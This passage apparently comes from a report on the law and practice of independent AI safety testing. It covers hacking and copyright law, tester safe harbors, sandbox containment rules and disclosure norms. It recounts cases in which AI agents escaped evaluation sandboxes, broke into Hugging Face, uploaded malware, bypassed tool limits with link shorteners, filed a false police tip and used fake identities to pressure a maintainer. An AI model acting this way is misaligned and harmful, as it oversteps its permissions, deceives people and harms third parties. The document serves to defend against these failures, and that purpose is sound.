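These provisions matter most when an agent reaches a stranger's server. The owner has given the tester no login, so the access is unauthorized on any reading of *Van Buren*. The tester can still dispute intent, because the Act punishes intentional access. If the agent unexpectedly escaped from a sandbox, the tester can argue that they never meant to access anything outside it. That argument is weaker if they told the agent to break into things, and weaker still if they saw it leave and let it keep running.

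### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

Federal prosecutors may decline to bring charges even if a test violates the CFAA. In May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* directed them for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy also says that violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If that section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and sometimes get the Deputy's approval, before going ahead.

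Unlike a developer's safe harbor, the policy applies no matter who owns the computer, as long as the researcher works in a way designed to avoid harm.

The Justice Department's policy is an instruction to prosecutors, not a right that a researcher can enforce. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors should decline to prosecute if the available evidence shows that the person was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. A tester may therefore have to convince an investigator first, perhaps after the police have taken their computers. Albert and colleagues warn that the department could change the policy overnight. The announcement is now in the department's web archive, under a general notice that archived material may be outdated, but archiving it doesn't mean that the policy has been withdrawn.

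The policy also does not affect civil suits under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. It does not bind state prosecutors either, who have their own laws. California's, for example, is very similar to the federal act. The Coalfire testers in Iowa faced state charges, so a federal policy would not have helped them.

### Why a study of behavior may not be security research

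The policy defines good-faith security research in almost the same words as HackerOne's 2022 safe harbor, and it fits AI testing just as poorly because the research must concern a "security flaw or vulnerability". A finding that a model resists shutdown in a certain share of runs is hard to describe as a security flaw in the computer that the researcher accessed. One could argue that an agent's habit of evading controls is itself a vulnerability in the service, and some cases are borderline, such as an agent that gets past a permission check.

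Falling outside the definition doesn't make the research illegal. A prosecutor would still have to show a violation of the CFAA, and a tester who only broke the terms of service could rely on both *Van Buren* and the policy's separate instruction on terms of service. The definition matters more when a tester does something that might count as unauthorized access, such as extracting hidden instructions. A security researcher who did that could cite the policy, but a behavior researcher might not be able to.

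Replication studies like Palisade's mostly don't need an exception for unauthorized access, because the researchers own or rent the machines that the agent attacks.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Copyright law can apply to AI safety tests. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

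In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council asked the Copyright Office to widen it to cover research on harmful outputs in general, and a group of academics including Longpre joined them. They settled on the term "trustworthiness research". The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of this research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult, supported an exemption, according to its own later account of the rulemaking.

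The opponents were an app developers' association, the organizations behind DVD and Blu-ray copy protection, and a coalition of copyright owners. They argued that the request was far too broad, and the disc organizations worried that it might cover any Blu-ray player with some AI in it. They also objected that contracts were the real obstacle to the research.

The U.S. Copyright Office largely agreed with that last point and refused the exemption in October 2024. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but concludes that section 1201 was not the obstacle to it. If a company closes a researcher's account, an exemption does not restore access. The Office quoted Longpre and colleagues' own remark that a legal safe harbor does not prevent account suspensions.

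It then went through the methods that researchers had described and found that most probably didn't break section 1201 anyway.

| What the tester does | The Copyright Office's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | Not circumvention, because the tester logs in with valid credentials |
| Slows requests down to stay within a rate limit | Closer to obeying the limit than to evading it |
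| Sends requests from changing internet addresses | Probably not circumvention, on a thin record |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Probably not circumvention, because the system processes it like any other prompt |
| Retrains a model so that it refuses less | Unlikely to be circumvention, because training is not an access control |
| Hacks the login system | Could violate section 1201 and other laws |

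The Office's reasoning on jailbreaks is the most useful part for testers. An access control normally requires a key, such as a password. A model's safeguards don't require one, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets past them. The Office therefore saw a jailbreak as a matter for the developer's terms of service.

NTIA disagreed on one point: it thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention, since developers train models not to reveal them. It also suggested that the existing exemption for security research might cover some AI research, because a harmful output could itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". A tester would need the same argument under the Justice Department's policy. The Office declined to adopt NTIA's argument, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand the exemption and partly because the exemption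 requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission.

#### Was the refusal a loss?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Office's reasoning for refusing an exemption good news, because it clarified that common research techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201. An exemption would have lasted three years and would not have protected researchers from account bans or contract claims. The Office also worried that granting one could imply that everything outside it was illegal.

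But unlike an exemption, the Office's view is not binding, and a court could disagree with it. The view also rests on what the Office calls a limited record, which dealt with prompts sent to chatbots. Agents are a harder case because they can do things the Office did not consider. If an agent exploits a hole in a developer's login system and reaches real model weights, the tester may face claims under both section 1201 and the CFAA.

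An act can also be legal under one of the two laws and illegal under the other. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question hold that logging in with someone else's valid password isn't circumvention under section 1201. It could still be unauthorized access under the CFAA. Palisade's agents searched the machines they attacked for login details. This was harmless on the researchers' own targets but could be a crime on anyone else's machines.

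The weakest part of the refusal is its treatment of research that never happened. The Office found no example of a study that section 1201 had stopped, but people who give up on a project because of legal advice seldom publish a paper about it, and NTIA was willing to give weight to researchers' own statements that the law deterred them. The Office did make fair points about two cases. One group had limited its tests of the Chinese chatbot Ernie because Baidu suspended accounts, but the group didn't mention section 1201. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, opened two more accounts and finished the project.

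#### The next round

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. New petitions were due by August 24, 2026. On October 28, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security research exemption, which Blaze and Bellovin petitioned to renew, should therefore continue.

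The Office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due by December 7, 2026, opponents' by February 22, 2027, and replies by March 22, 2027. In 2024, the Office invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself obstructs their work. They would need something like a lawyer's letter that cites section 1201 or a project that a university stopped because of it, rather than just evidence of closed accounts.

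### Breach of contract

A developer can sue a tester by arguing that they agreed to its terms and broke them, without accusing them of hacking. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes how claims for breach of contract and for trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) have begun to fill the gap left by *Van Buren*. A tester's good faith is generally no defense to a contract claim.

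A developer usually can't recover much unless it can show a loss, and a few hundred prompts cost it very little. The expense of defending a lawsuit is probably a bigger threat to a researcher than the damages. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on independent tests of health chatbots, lists steps that platforms may take against breaches without suing: closing accounts, blocking internet addresses and sending letters demanding that the person stop.

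The terms may also become stricter. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that AI companies' terms typically do so over time, and that some already block academic testing in sensitive areas. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. The addendum would suit a university, which already has an ethics board, better than a researcher working alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supports a safe harbor for outside evaluators, and notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in a March 2024 open letter.

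Contractual safe harbors like HackerOne's can remove this risk, but only if the developer adopts them. Even then, Longpre and colleagues point out, the company's promise protects the researcher only from civil claims, because a company can't bind a prosecutor.

### Countries that protect researchers by statute

Some countries have put the protection into law, so that it doesn't depend on a prosecutor's policy or a company's goodwill.

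Since February 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in Belgian systems without the owner's consent. They must have no intent to defraud or harm, do no more than necessary, and report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They also need the center's agreement before they publish. The current version of the law, from 2024, requires a first notice within 24 hours of the discovery and a full report within 72.

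Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law in December 2025, through Decree-Law 125/2025. Access that would otherwise be a crime is not punishable if the researcher's only aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them. The researcher may not seek any gain beyond normal pay and must report any vulnerabilities immediately. The law excludes some methods, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing and installing malware.

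Latvia may also add a safe harbor for researchers to its national cybersecurity law. A public consultation on the proposal closed on August 28 (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act made unauthorized access a crime in 1990 and provided no defense for research. Security companies have campaigned for years to change this. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain limits.

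These laws improve protection for people who look for security holes in software, but they do less for people who study model behavior. The Belgian and Portuguese protections both concern vulnerabilities, so a researcher who counts how often a model resists shutdown faces the same problem of definition as in the United States. A self-copying agent might also count as malware, which the Portuguese protection does not allow. Reporting deadlines are also hard to apply, because it may take hundreds of runs to establish that a model has a tendency, and it is unclear on which run the researcher "discovered" it.

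National protections also apply only within a country's borders. Palisade ran its chain of copies on rented machines in four countries. If a copy had spread to someone else's server, the law of that server's country might have applied instead of the researchers' own.

### Does AI law protect outside testers?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalized in July 2025, comes closest to protecting researchers who test a model without the developer's agreement. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

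Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to involve independent external evaluators before they release a model that might pose systemic risks. They are exempt in some cases, for example if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find qualified evaluators. After release, they agree to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access for further testing, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards.

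The code also includes a promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. The promise against technical retaliation should cover closing an account, which most safe harbors leave out. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure.

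The developer publishes the criteria and decides which applicants meet them, and the promise covers only those it accepts. An uninvited tester who uses an ordinary account without applying can't count on it. The code does at least show that large developers will agree to protect testers from lawsuits and protect their accounts if a regulator asks.

A requirement that developers undergo audits, like the one in Illinois's SB 315, gives the auditor a reason to examine the company and the company a reason to cooperate. By itself, it does not protect a graduate student who tests a model through a paid account. A federal system of licensed evaluators would also leave unlicensed researchers unprotected unless Congress covered them.

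*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) outlines what a broader law could contain. Its safe harbor would protect auditors and independent researchers from legal claims and account suspensions if they disclosed their findings responsibly, took no sensitive information and broke no other laws. That last condition would limit the safe harbor's value in the hardest cases, because whether the tester broke another law is often what is in dispute. Developers could promise much the same protection in their own terms before any legislature acts.

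None of these protections reliably covers a tester whose agent harms a third party. The Justice Department's policy comes closest, but it applies only to federal charges and only to security research.

| Source of protection | From a prosecutor | From the developer | From a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Buren* | Breaking terms of service is probably not a federal crime by itself | Limits CFAA suits, but not contract claims | None if the agent enters a computer without permission |
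| Justice Department policy of 2022 | No federal charges for good-faith security research; doubtful for studies of behavior | None | None |
| Copyright Office's reasoning of 2024 | Suggests that common prompting methods don't violate section 1201, but doesn't bind courts | The same, but no help with contracts or accounts | Little, because it dealt with developers' own platforms |
| A developer's safe harbor | None | No lawsuit for research within the rules; accounts usually left out | At most a statement of support |
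| Belgian and Portuguese law | No punishment for vulnerability research within strict conditions | Mainly protects against criminal charges | Mainly protects against criminal charges, whoever owns the system |
| EU code of practice | None | No legal or technical retaliation against evaluators the developer has accepted | None |

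## How should a test be contained so that it harms no one else?

A tester whose agent gets into a stranger's computer can't count on a safe harbor or a research exemption, so it is much better to keep the agent out. This is hard even for organizations with far more staff and money than most outside testers. In 2026, agents reached outsiders' systems during tests by OpenAI, by Anthropic and one of its contractors, and by the UK AI Security Institute.

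### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service and used it to get online. They then collected login credentials that people had left exposed on public web pages. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets.

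According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to a group of connected servers. They went from a single worker to that level of access in less than 13 hours. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

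OpenAI did not notice at first that its test had caused a break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in another run of the same test. Staff connected that activity to the break-in on July 20, nine days after the first intrusion, and OpenAI went public a day later.

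There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test but said there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken over the supporting service with administrator rights. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

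OpenAI had alarms and people on call, and those people looked at the right evidence two weeks before the break-in, but they had no rule requiring them to stop.

### Other tests that reached strangers

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July had a simpler cause. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the test environments, left those environments connected to the internet. In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Anthropic could reach only two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

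Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds this fourth case, which happened in January and came to light in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK institute, AISI, deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking exercise in late July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, in 10 of which agents took actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

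An agent can cause trouble for strangers even outside a hacking test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a fee or access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-reading tool. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

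The best-known case happened on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude used its form to submit a tip saying that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, almost twelve weeks later, according to CBS News.

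Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. That seems fair for the tip that nobody read, but outsiders can't check the other cases because Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organizations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

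### Whose permission does a test need?

A developer's permission covers only its own systems, like the state's letter in the Iowa courthouse case. Agents add another problem, because authorizing a model to attack one target doesn't limit where it goes, as the security company Sophos explains in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, but they also used a stranger's account at a storage service and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI hadn't chosen any of these targets, so it could not have asked their owners for consent.

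Testers can get consent only from parties they can name in advance, so containment has to protect everyone else. The parties they can name include the owner of every target machine, the cloud company that rents out the machines, and the university or employer whose network carries the traffic. Large cloud companies generally let customers attack their own rented machines within published limits. But a cloud company may treat software that copies itself as malware, which its terms are likely to forbid, so a team planning a replication test should describe the test plainly to the company and get the answer in writing.

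Small groups are at a disadvantage in containing tests because they seldom have a security team or anyone on call at night. But two people can follow four agents closely, which nobody could do with 1,200. An ordinary paid account also has the developer's safety filters on, whereas the hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI ran without them. A group that uses an open-weight model has no such filters unless it adds its own.

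### Controls and the failures they prevent

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most specific published guidance. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These don't bind a researcher with an ordinary account, but such a researcher could easily adopt most of them. AISI has also published lessons for evaluators, which largely agree with Anthropic's practices.

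The first control is to run the test on machines that hold nothing else and share nothing with other systems. OpenAI had put each agent in its own container, but all the containers used one internal server for software packages, and the agents used that server both to exchange messages and to get out. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that one flaw isn't enough to let an agent out. An outside tester can get much of the same benefit from a separate cloud account or a few spare computers on a separate network.

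Those machines should have no live internet access by default. This would have prevented the incidents at AISI and the false police tip. Someone also has to check that the connection is closed, since Anthropic and Irregular each mistakenly believed it was. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify this before every evaluation. It also wants them to let the model look for holes in the sandbox first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the sandbox should connect only to those servers, and the API key used to bill for access should stay outside the sandbox.

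Any passwords and data on the machines should be fake. An agent that escapes with a real key can use it elsewhere, and OpenAI's agents used a real login they all shared to gain administrator rights. Invented names should not match real websites' names. In four runs at Irregular, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real one. Internet addresses ending in ".test" avoid this problem because nobody can register them.

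A time limit reduces both the cost of a test and the chance of trouble. OpenAI found that the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Spending limits keep an agent from renting more machines or buying services. One Claude agent tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. Testers should use a spending limit that the cloud company enforces, because many budget alerts only send an email.

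A tester can prevent some misbehavior by confirming before each run that the target is online and that the task has a solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, an error in the prompt made some tasks look unsolvable without going out of bounds, and in two of Anthropic's July incidents Claude had trouble reaching its intended target. These checks won't prevent all misbehavior, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

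The prompt should state what the agent may access. Anthropic recommends writing this as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim can persuade the model that real systems are simulated. Instructions can make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated its test with the prompt and harness from one of its products, attacks on infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. But an agent may ignore an instruction, so the test still needs a closed network.

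A person should watch while agents are running. AISI's agents misbehaved for about three days before general security monitoring detected traffic through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped everything within about an hour. Someone watching the runs might have prevented most of those three days of misbehavior. For long tests, Anthropic recommends an automated monitor that is given the test's scope, and that alerts a human and ends the run if an agent goes outside it.

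The watcher also needs stop conditions, written before the test starts. The staff who looked at OpenAI's test on June 27 had to decide on the spot whether a hacking agent's behavior was strange enough to stop the test. Under the company's new rules, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule would probably have prevented the break-in if it had applied in June. There should also be a rule for restarting, because OpenAI resumed its tests after fixing one hole and the agents found another within a day.

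Deleting copies and leftovers after every run keeps one agent from building on another's work. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. AISI's agents picked up accounts that a previous agent had left on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Models can also be hard to keep track of. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down every use of the model family involved, but then found another version still in use on July 29.

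Finally, the tester needs emergency phone numbers for the cloud company and the target's owner, and a stranger who sees an attack needs a way to reach the tester. Labeling the test traffic with a phone number would help if the agent got out by accident, although an agent that hides its tracks might remove the label.

### Rules of engagement for a replication test

Suppose a small university team wants to repeat Palisade's basic replication experiment with an open-weight model. One page could cover the necessary permissions and limits. The numbers here are only examples.

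| Subject | What the team agrees |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how often an agent can install a working copy of a model on a second machine, when told to |
| Signatures | The lead researcher and the university's head of information security |
| Outside permission | Written consent from the cloud company for self-copying software on the listed machines; a check of the model's license |
| Machines in scope | Only those on the attached list, which hold nothing else; the cloud company's own systems are off limits |
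| Network | No route to the internet; a team member tests this before each session |
| Data | Invented passwords and files only; the weights are already on the first machine |
| Instructions to the agent | The prompt lists the permitted machines and forbids contact with any other |
| Copies | One per run; the run ends when the copy answers its first request |
| Time | 40 runs of at most two hours, four at a time, during working hours |
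| Money | $2,000 in total; the cloud account cannot rent further machines |
| Supervision | A named person watches every session and may disconnect the machines without asking anyone |
| Stop at once if | An agent tries to contact an unlisted machine, an unexpected copy appears, the logs stop, or the watcher has to leave |
| Restart | Only after both signatories know the cause and agree in writing |
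| Clean-up | Erase the machines after each run and keep the logs on a computer no agent can reach; after an incident, disconnect the machines and save the evidence before erasing anything |
| Emergency | A phone number that someone answers at all hours until the last machine is erased; contacts for the cloud company's abuse desk and the university's lawyers |

These limits are practical. A person watching forty two-hour runs, four at a time, would need 20 hours, or about three working days, for each model. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for one replication, so the time limit would cut off few successful runs.

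The rules exclude part of the original study. To repeat Palisade's chain of copies, the team would have to put four stand-in machines on one closed network and write separate terms for copies that make more copies. This setup would lose fairly little, since Palisade's copies didn't have to find their own targets either. Agents also couldn't download the model from Hugging Face, so the success rate might be a little lower.

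A test of a closed model would need the developer's permission and one exception to the network rule, to connect to the developer's servers. Guan and colleagues' test of a computer worm ran for 2,520 hours in all, which is too long for anyone to watch personally. A test of that length needs an automated monitor that can end the run and someone on call who can reach the machines.

### Does isolation make the results unrealistic?

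AISI had a sensible reason for allowing internet access. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a test without the internet may underestimate what a model could do for that attacker. Testers who report that a model is safe because it failed without internet access could be badly wrong.

For capability tests, a closed network can supply most of what the agent would get online. Testers can copy manuals, software packages and security advisories onto it beforehand. Guan and colleagues' worm spread widely on an isolated network, so isolation doesn't rule out a strong result. The copies have to be complete enough that a missing file doesn't make the task impossible. They should also be stored inside the closed network, because the OpenAI agents escaped through a service meant to provide software packages safely.

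The objection is more serious for tests of what a model does unasked. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may behave better or worse than it otherwise would, and it is hard to predict which. During one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading its package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that everything was simulated and uploaded it. An isolated test could therefore make a model look more reckless than it would be with real people. But a model that suspects it is being graded might behave better than usual.

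AISI's accident produced evidence that a sealed test could not have. AISI called the episode the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic later built simulations that drew on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, in which another model imitated the responses of outside systems. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed tasks attacked simulated outsiders, but several of its public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The published results don't show whether those models are better behaved than the ones in the incidents or whether the simulation left out something that mattered.

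Even so, the open-source maintainer never agreed to take part in an experiment on whether an AI would deceive them. A psychologist normally couldn't do this to strangers without an ethics board's review, and the case for letting an agent do it is weaker, because the tester doesn't know what the agent will try. A better way to make the test realistic is to recruit people who agree to play the maintainers, and not tell the agent which accounts are real.

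Some tests may still need a live internet connection. Anthropic now considers this case by case, based on whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. AISI will require a justification and is building finer network controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. A small group without a tested automatic cutoff should leave these tests to others. Read-only web access isn't a safe compromise unless something outside the agent enforces the limit, because Claude used link shorteners to get around the limits of its own tool.

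### Who is liable when a test escapes?

A victim can't sue the agent, so the claim will be against the tester, the developer, whoever built the test environment, or several of them. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a loss that the law recognizes. Unlike most hacking charges, such a claim doesn't depend on what the tester intended.

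The tester is the most obvious defendant because they chose the instructions and the containment. Since the summer of 2026, when three organizations published detailed reports of agents leaving their exercises and attacking strangers, testers have had a much weaker argument that nobody expected this. A court can also compare the tester's precautions with published practices such as Anthropic's, even if the tester never signed them.

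Following common practice isn't a complete defense. AISI noted that its settings, including open internet access, had been common in frontier AI evaluations. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios. The court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could apply to AI testers who all leave out a cheap safeguard.

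A victim with a good case might still recover little. Courts in many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time spent investigating and replacing passwords. The victim would have a better chance if the agent destroyed data or if a contract covered the loss.

The developer's share of responsibility depends on what it contributed. When a company removes a model's safeguards for an evaluator, or assures the evaluator that an environment is sealed, it helps create the risk. It may also know things about the model that the evaluator doesn't. OpenAI had seen agents misuse its package server since May, and an outside evaluator who received the same model without that warning would have prepared for the wrong problem. In its July report, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is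 a good attitude for engineers, but it doesn't determine how Anthropic and Irregular would divide any damages.

An invited evaluator and the developer can settle in their agreement who pays for any damage. It would make sense for the party that controls the network to pay if the network fails, and for the developer to pay if it withheld a known danger. An uninvited tester has no such agreement, and the terms of a paid account commonly make the customer responsible for what happens through it. A university is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, but perhaps not for a student's private project. Independent researchers may have to pay for damage themselves, so they should ask an insurer in writing whether a policy covers damage by an agent that was told to hack something.

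## Who should be told about a finding, and how soon?

A tester who has run a safe experiment still has to decide whom to tell about the result. Nobody had settled this before the July break-in. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

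Software security has a routine for such cases, coordinated disclosure, and most proposals for AI start from it.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The person who finds a flaw privately describes it to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software. The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw, works out which versions have it, and releases a fix. Then both publish. The vendor tells users what to install, and the finder usually explains the technical details.

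Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers its dealings with outsiders, such as how it receives reports and issues advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work in between, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Neither sets a general deadline, so finders and coordinators set their own.

A coordinator is a third party that helps when the finder can't reach the vendor or when many vendors share a flaw. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC first checks the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it tries to reach the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt. The vendor and the finder typically see a draft one or two weeks before publication, but CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its own website.

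CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day disclosure deadline that applies whether or not a patch exists. The center will probably shorten it if attackers are already using the flaw, and lengthen it if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw under its *90+30 policy*. If a vendor releases a patch in time, the team waits 30 days after its release to publish details, so that users can install the patch. A vendor that needs slightly longer than 90 days can ask for 14 more. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

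Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has been testing an early notice (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. It does this mainly to alert companies that build on the vendor's product and will have to pass its fix on to their own customers. On November 3, 2026, the public list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* included six overdue flaws. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the team had reported the oldest of them in March.

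### Why there is a deadline

Delaying publication gives the vendor time to protect its users, and a fixed end date gives the finder some leverage. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's regularly updated FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time.

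Those figures have no control group, and some of the effect probably comes from Google's name. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. A doctoral student who sets the same 90-day deadline has less leverage over a company, which is a good reason to go through a coordinator.

Publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Project Zero argues that its reports give them little help, because each report usually describes only one of the several flaws an attack needs, so an attacker would still have a lot of work to do. This argument is weaker for AI models, since a prompt that gets a model to attack something may work for anyone who pastes it in.

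### How the Spectre embargo leaked

When several companies have to fix the same flaw, they often agree to an embargo, under which everyone who knows about it stays silent until a set date. Spectre and Meltdown required an unusually large one. These flaws in modern processors let a program read memory that should have been closed to it. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre on June 1, 2017. The chip makers couldn't solve the problem alone, so Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the developers of Linux also had to change their software. The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018.

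The news came out a week early. Linux programmers work in public, so outsiders could see them rushing through a large change to how the system protects its memory, for which they gave no convincing explanation. On December 26, an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips were safe from the attacks the change guarded against, and briefly described how such an attack would work. On January 2, The Register ran a story about a serious flaw in Intel's chips. The companies went public the next day, 216 days after the first report. Google Project Zero counts this as one of ten exceptions to its deadlines in 2,103 cases.

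The embargo had also left out people who needed the information. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke. Some smaller cloud companies and operating system projects could start work only once the flaws were public.

Project Zero now declines by default to share its reports with third parties. It has seen embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC, by contrast, generally informs anyone it trusts who can help, often including vendors whose products don't have the flaw. Both policies are defensible, but CERT/CC's seems to suit AI better, because nobody knows at first which models share a behavior.

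Spectre is also a useful comparison because it was a class of flaws that no single patch could remove. The fixes made attacks harder but often slowed computers, and researchers kept finding new variants for years.

### What changes when the flaw is a behavior

In the earlier example, a researcher's agent tried to send a folder of dummy weights to an outside address in 3 of 100 runs. The developer first has to confirm this, but at that rate 20 repeat runs would more likely than not show no attempts. The model may also have changed since the test. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, points out that users of hosted products often can't see which version they are using.

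Researchers also have difficulty telling when the developer has fixed the problem. Suppose the developer retrains the model, and the researcher then sees no attempts in another 100 runs. If retraining had only reduced the rate from 3% to 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of that result. The researcher would need about 300 runs without an attempt to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

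The developer may also have trained the model on the exact scenario in the report, in which case the model might behave well only there. A tester can check for this by withholding a few variations of the test and running them after the fix. It would help if both sides agreed beforehand on how rare the behavior must be to count as fixed.

A tester who finds a tendency in one model should expect that others may have it, as happened in Sehwag and colleagues' tests. A software coordinator can often find out which vendors use a piece of faulty code, but with models somebody has to run the test on each one. Running the same test on two or three rival models usually takes little extra work and shows which other developers to contact.

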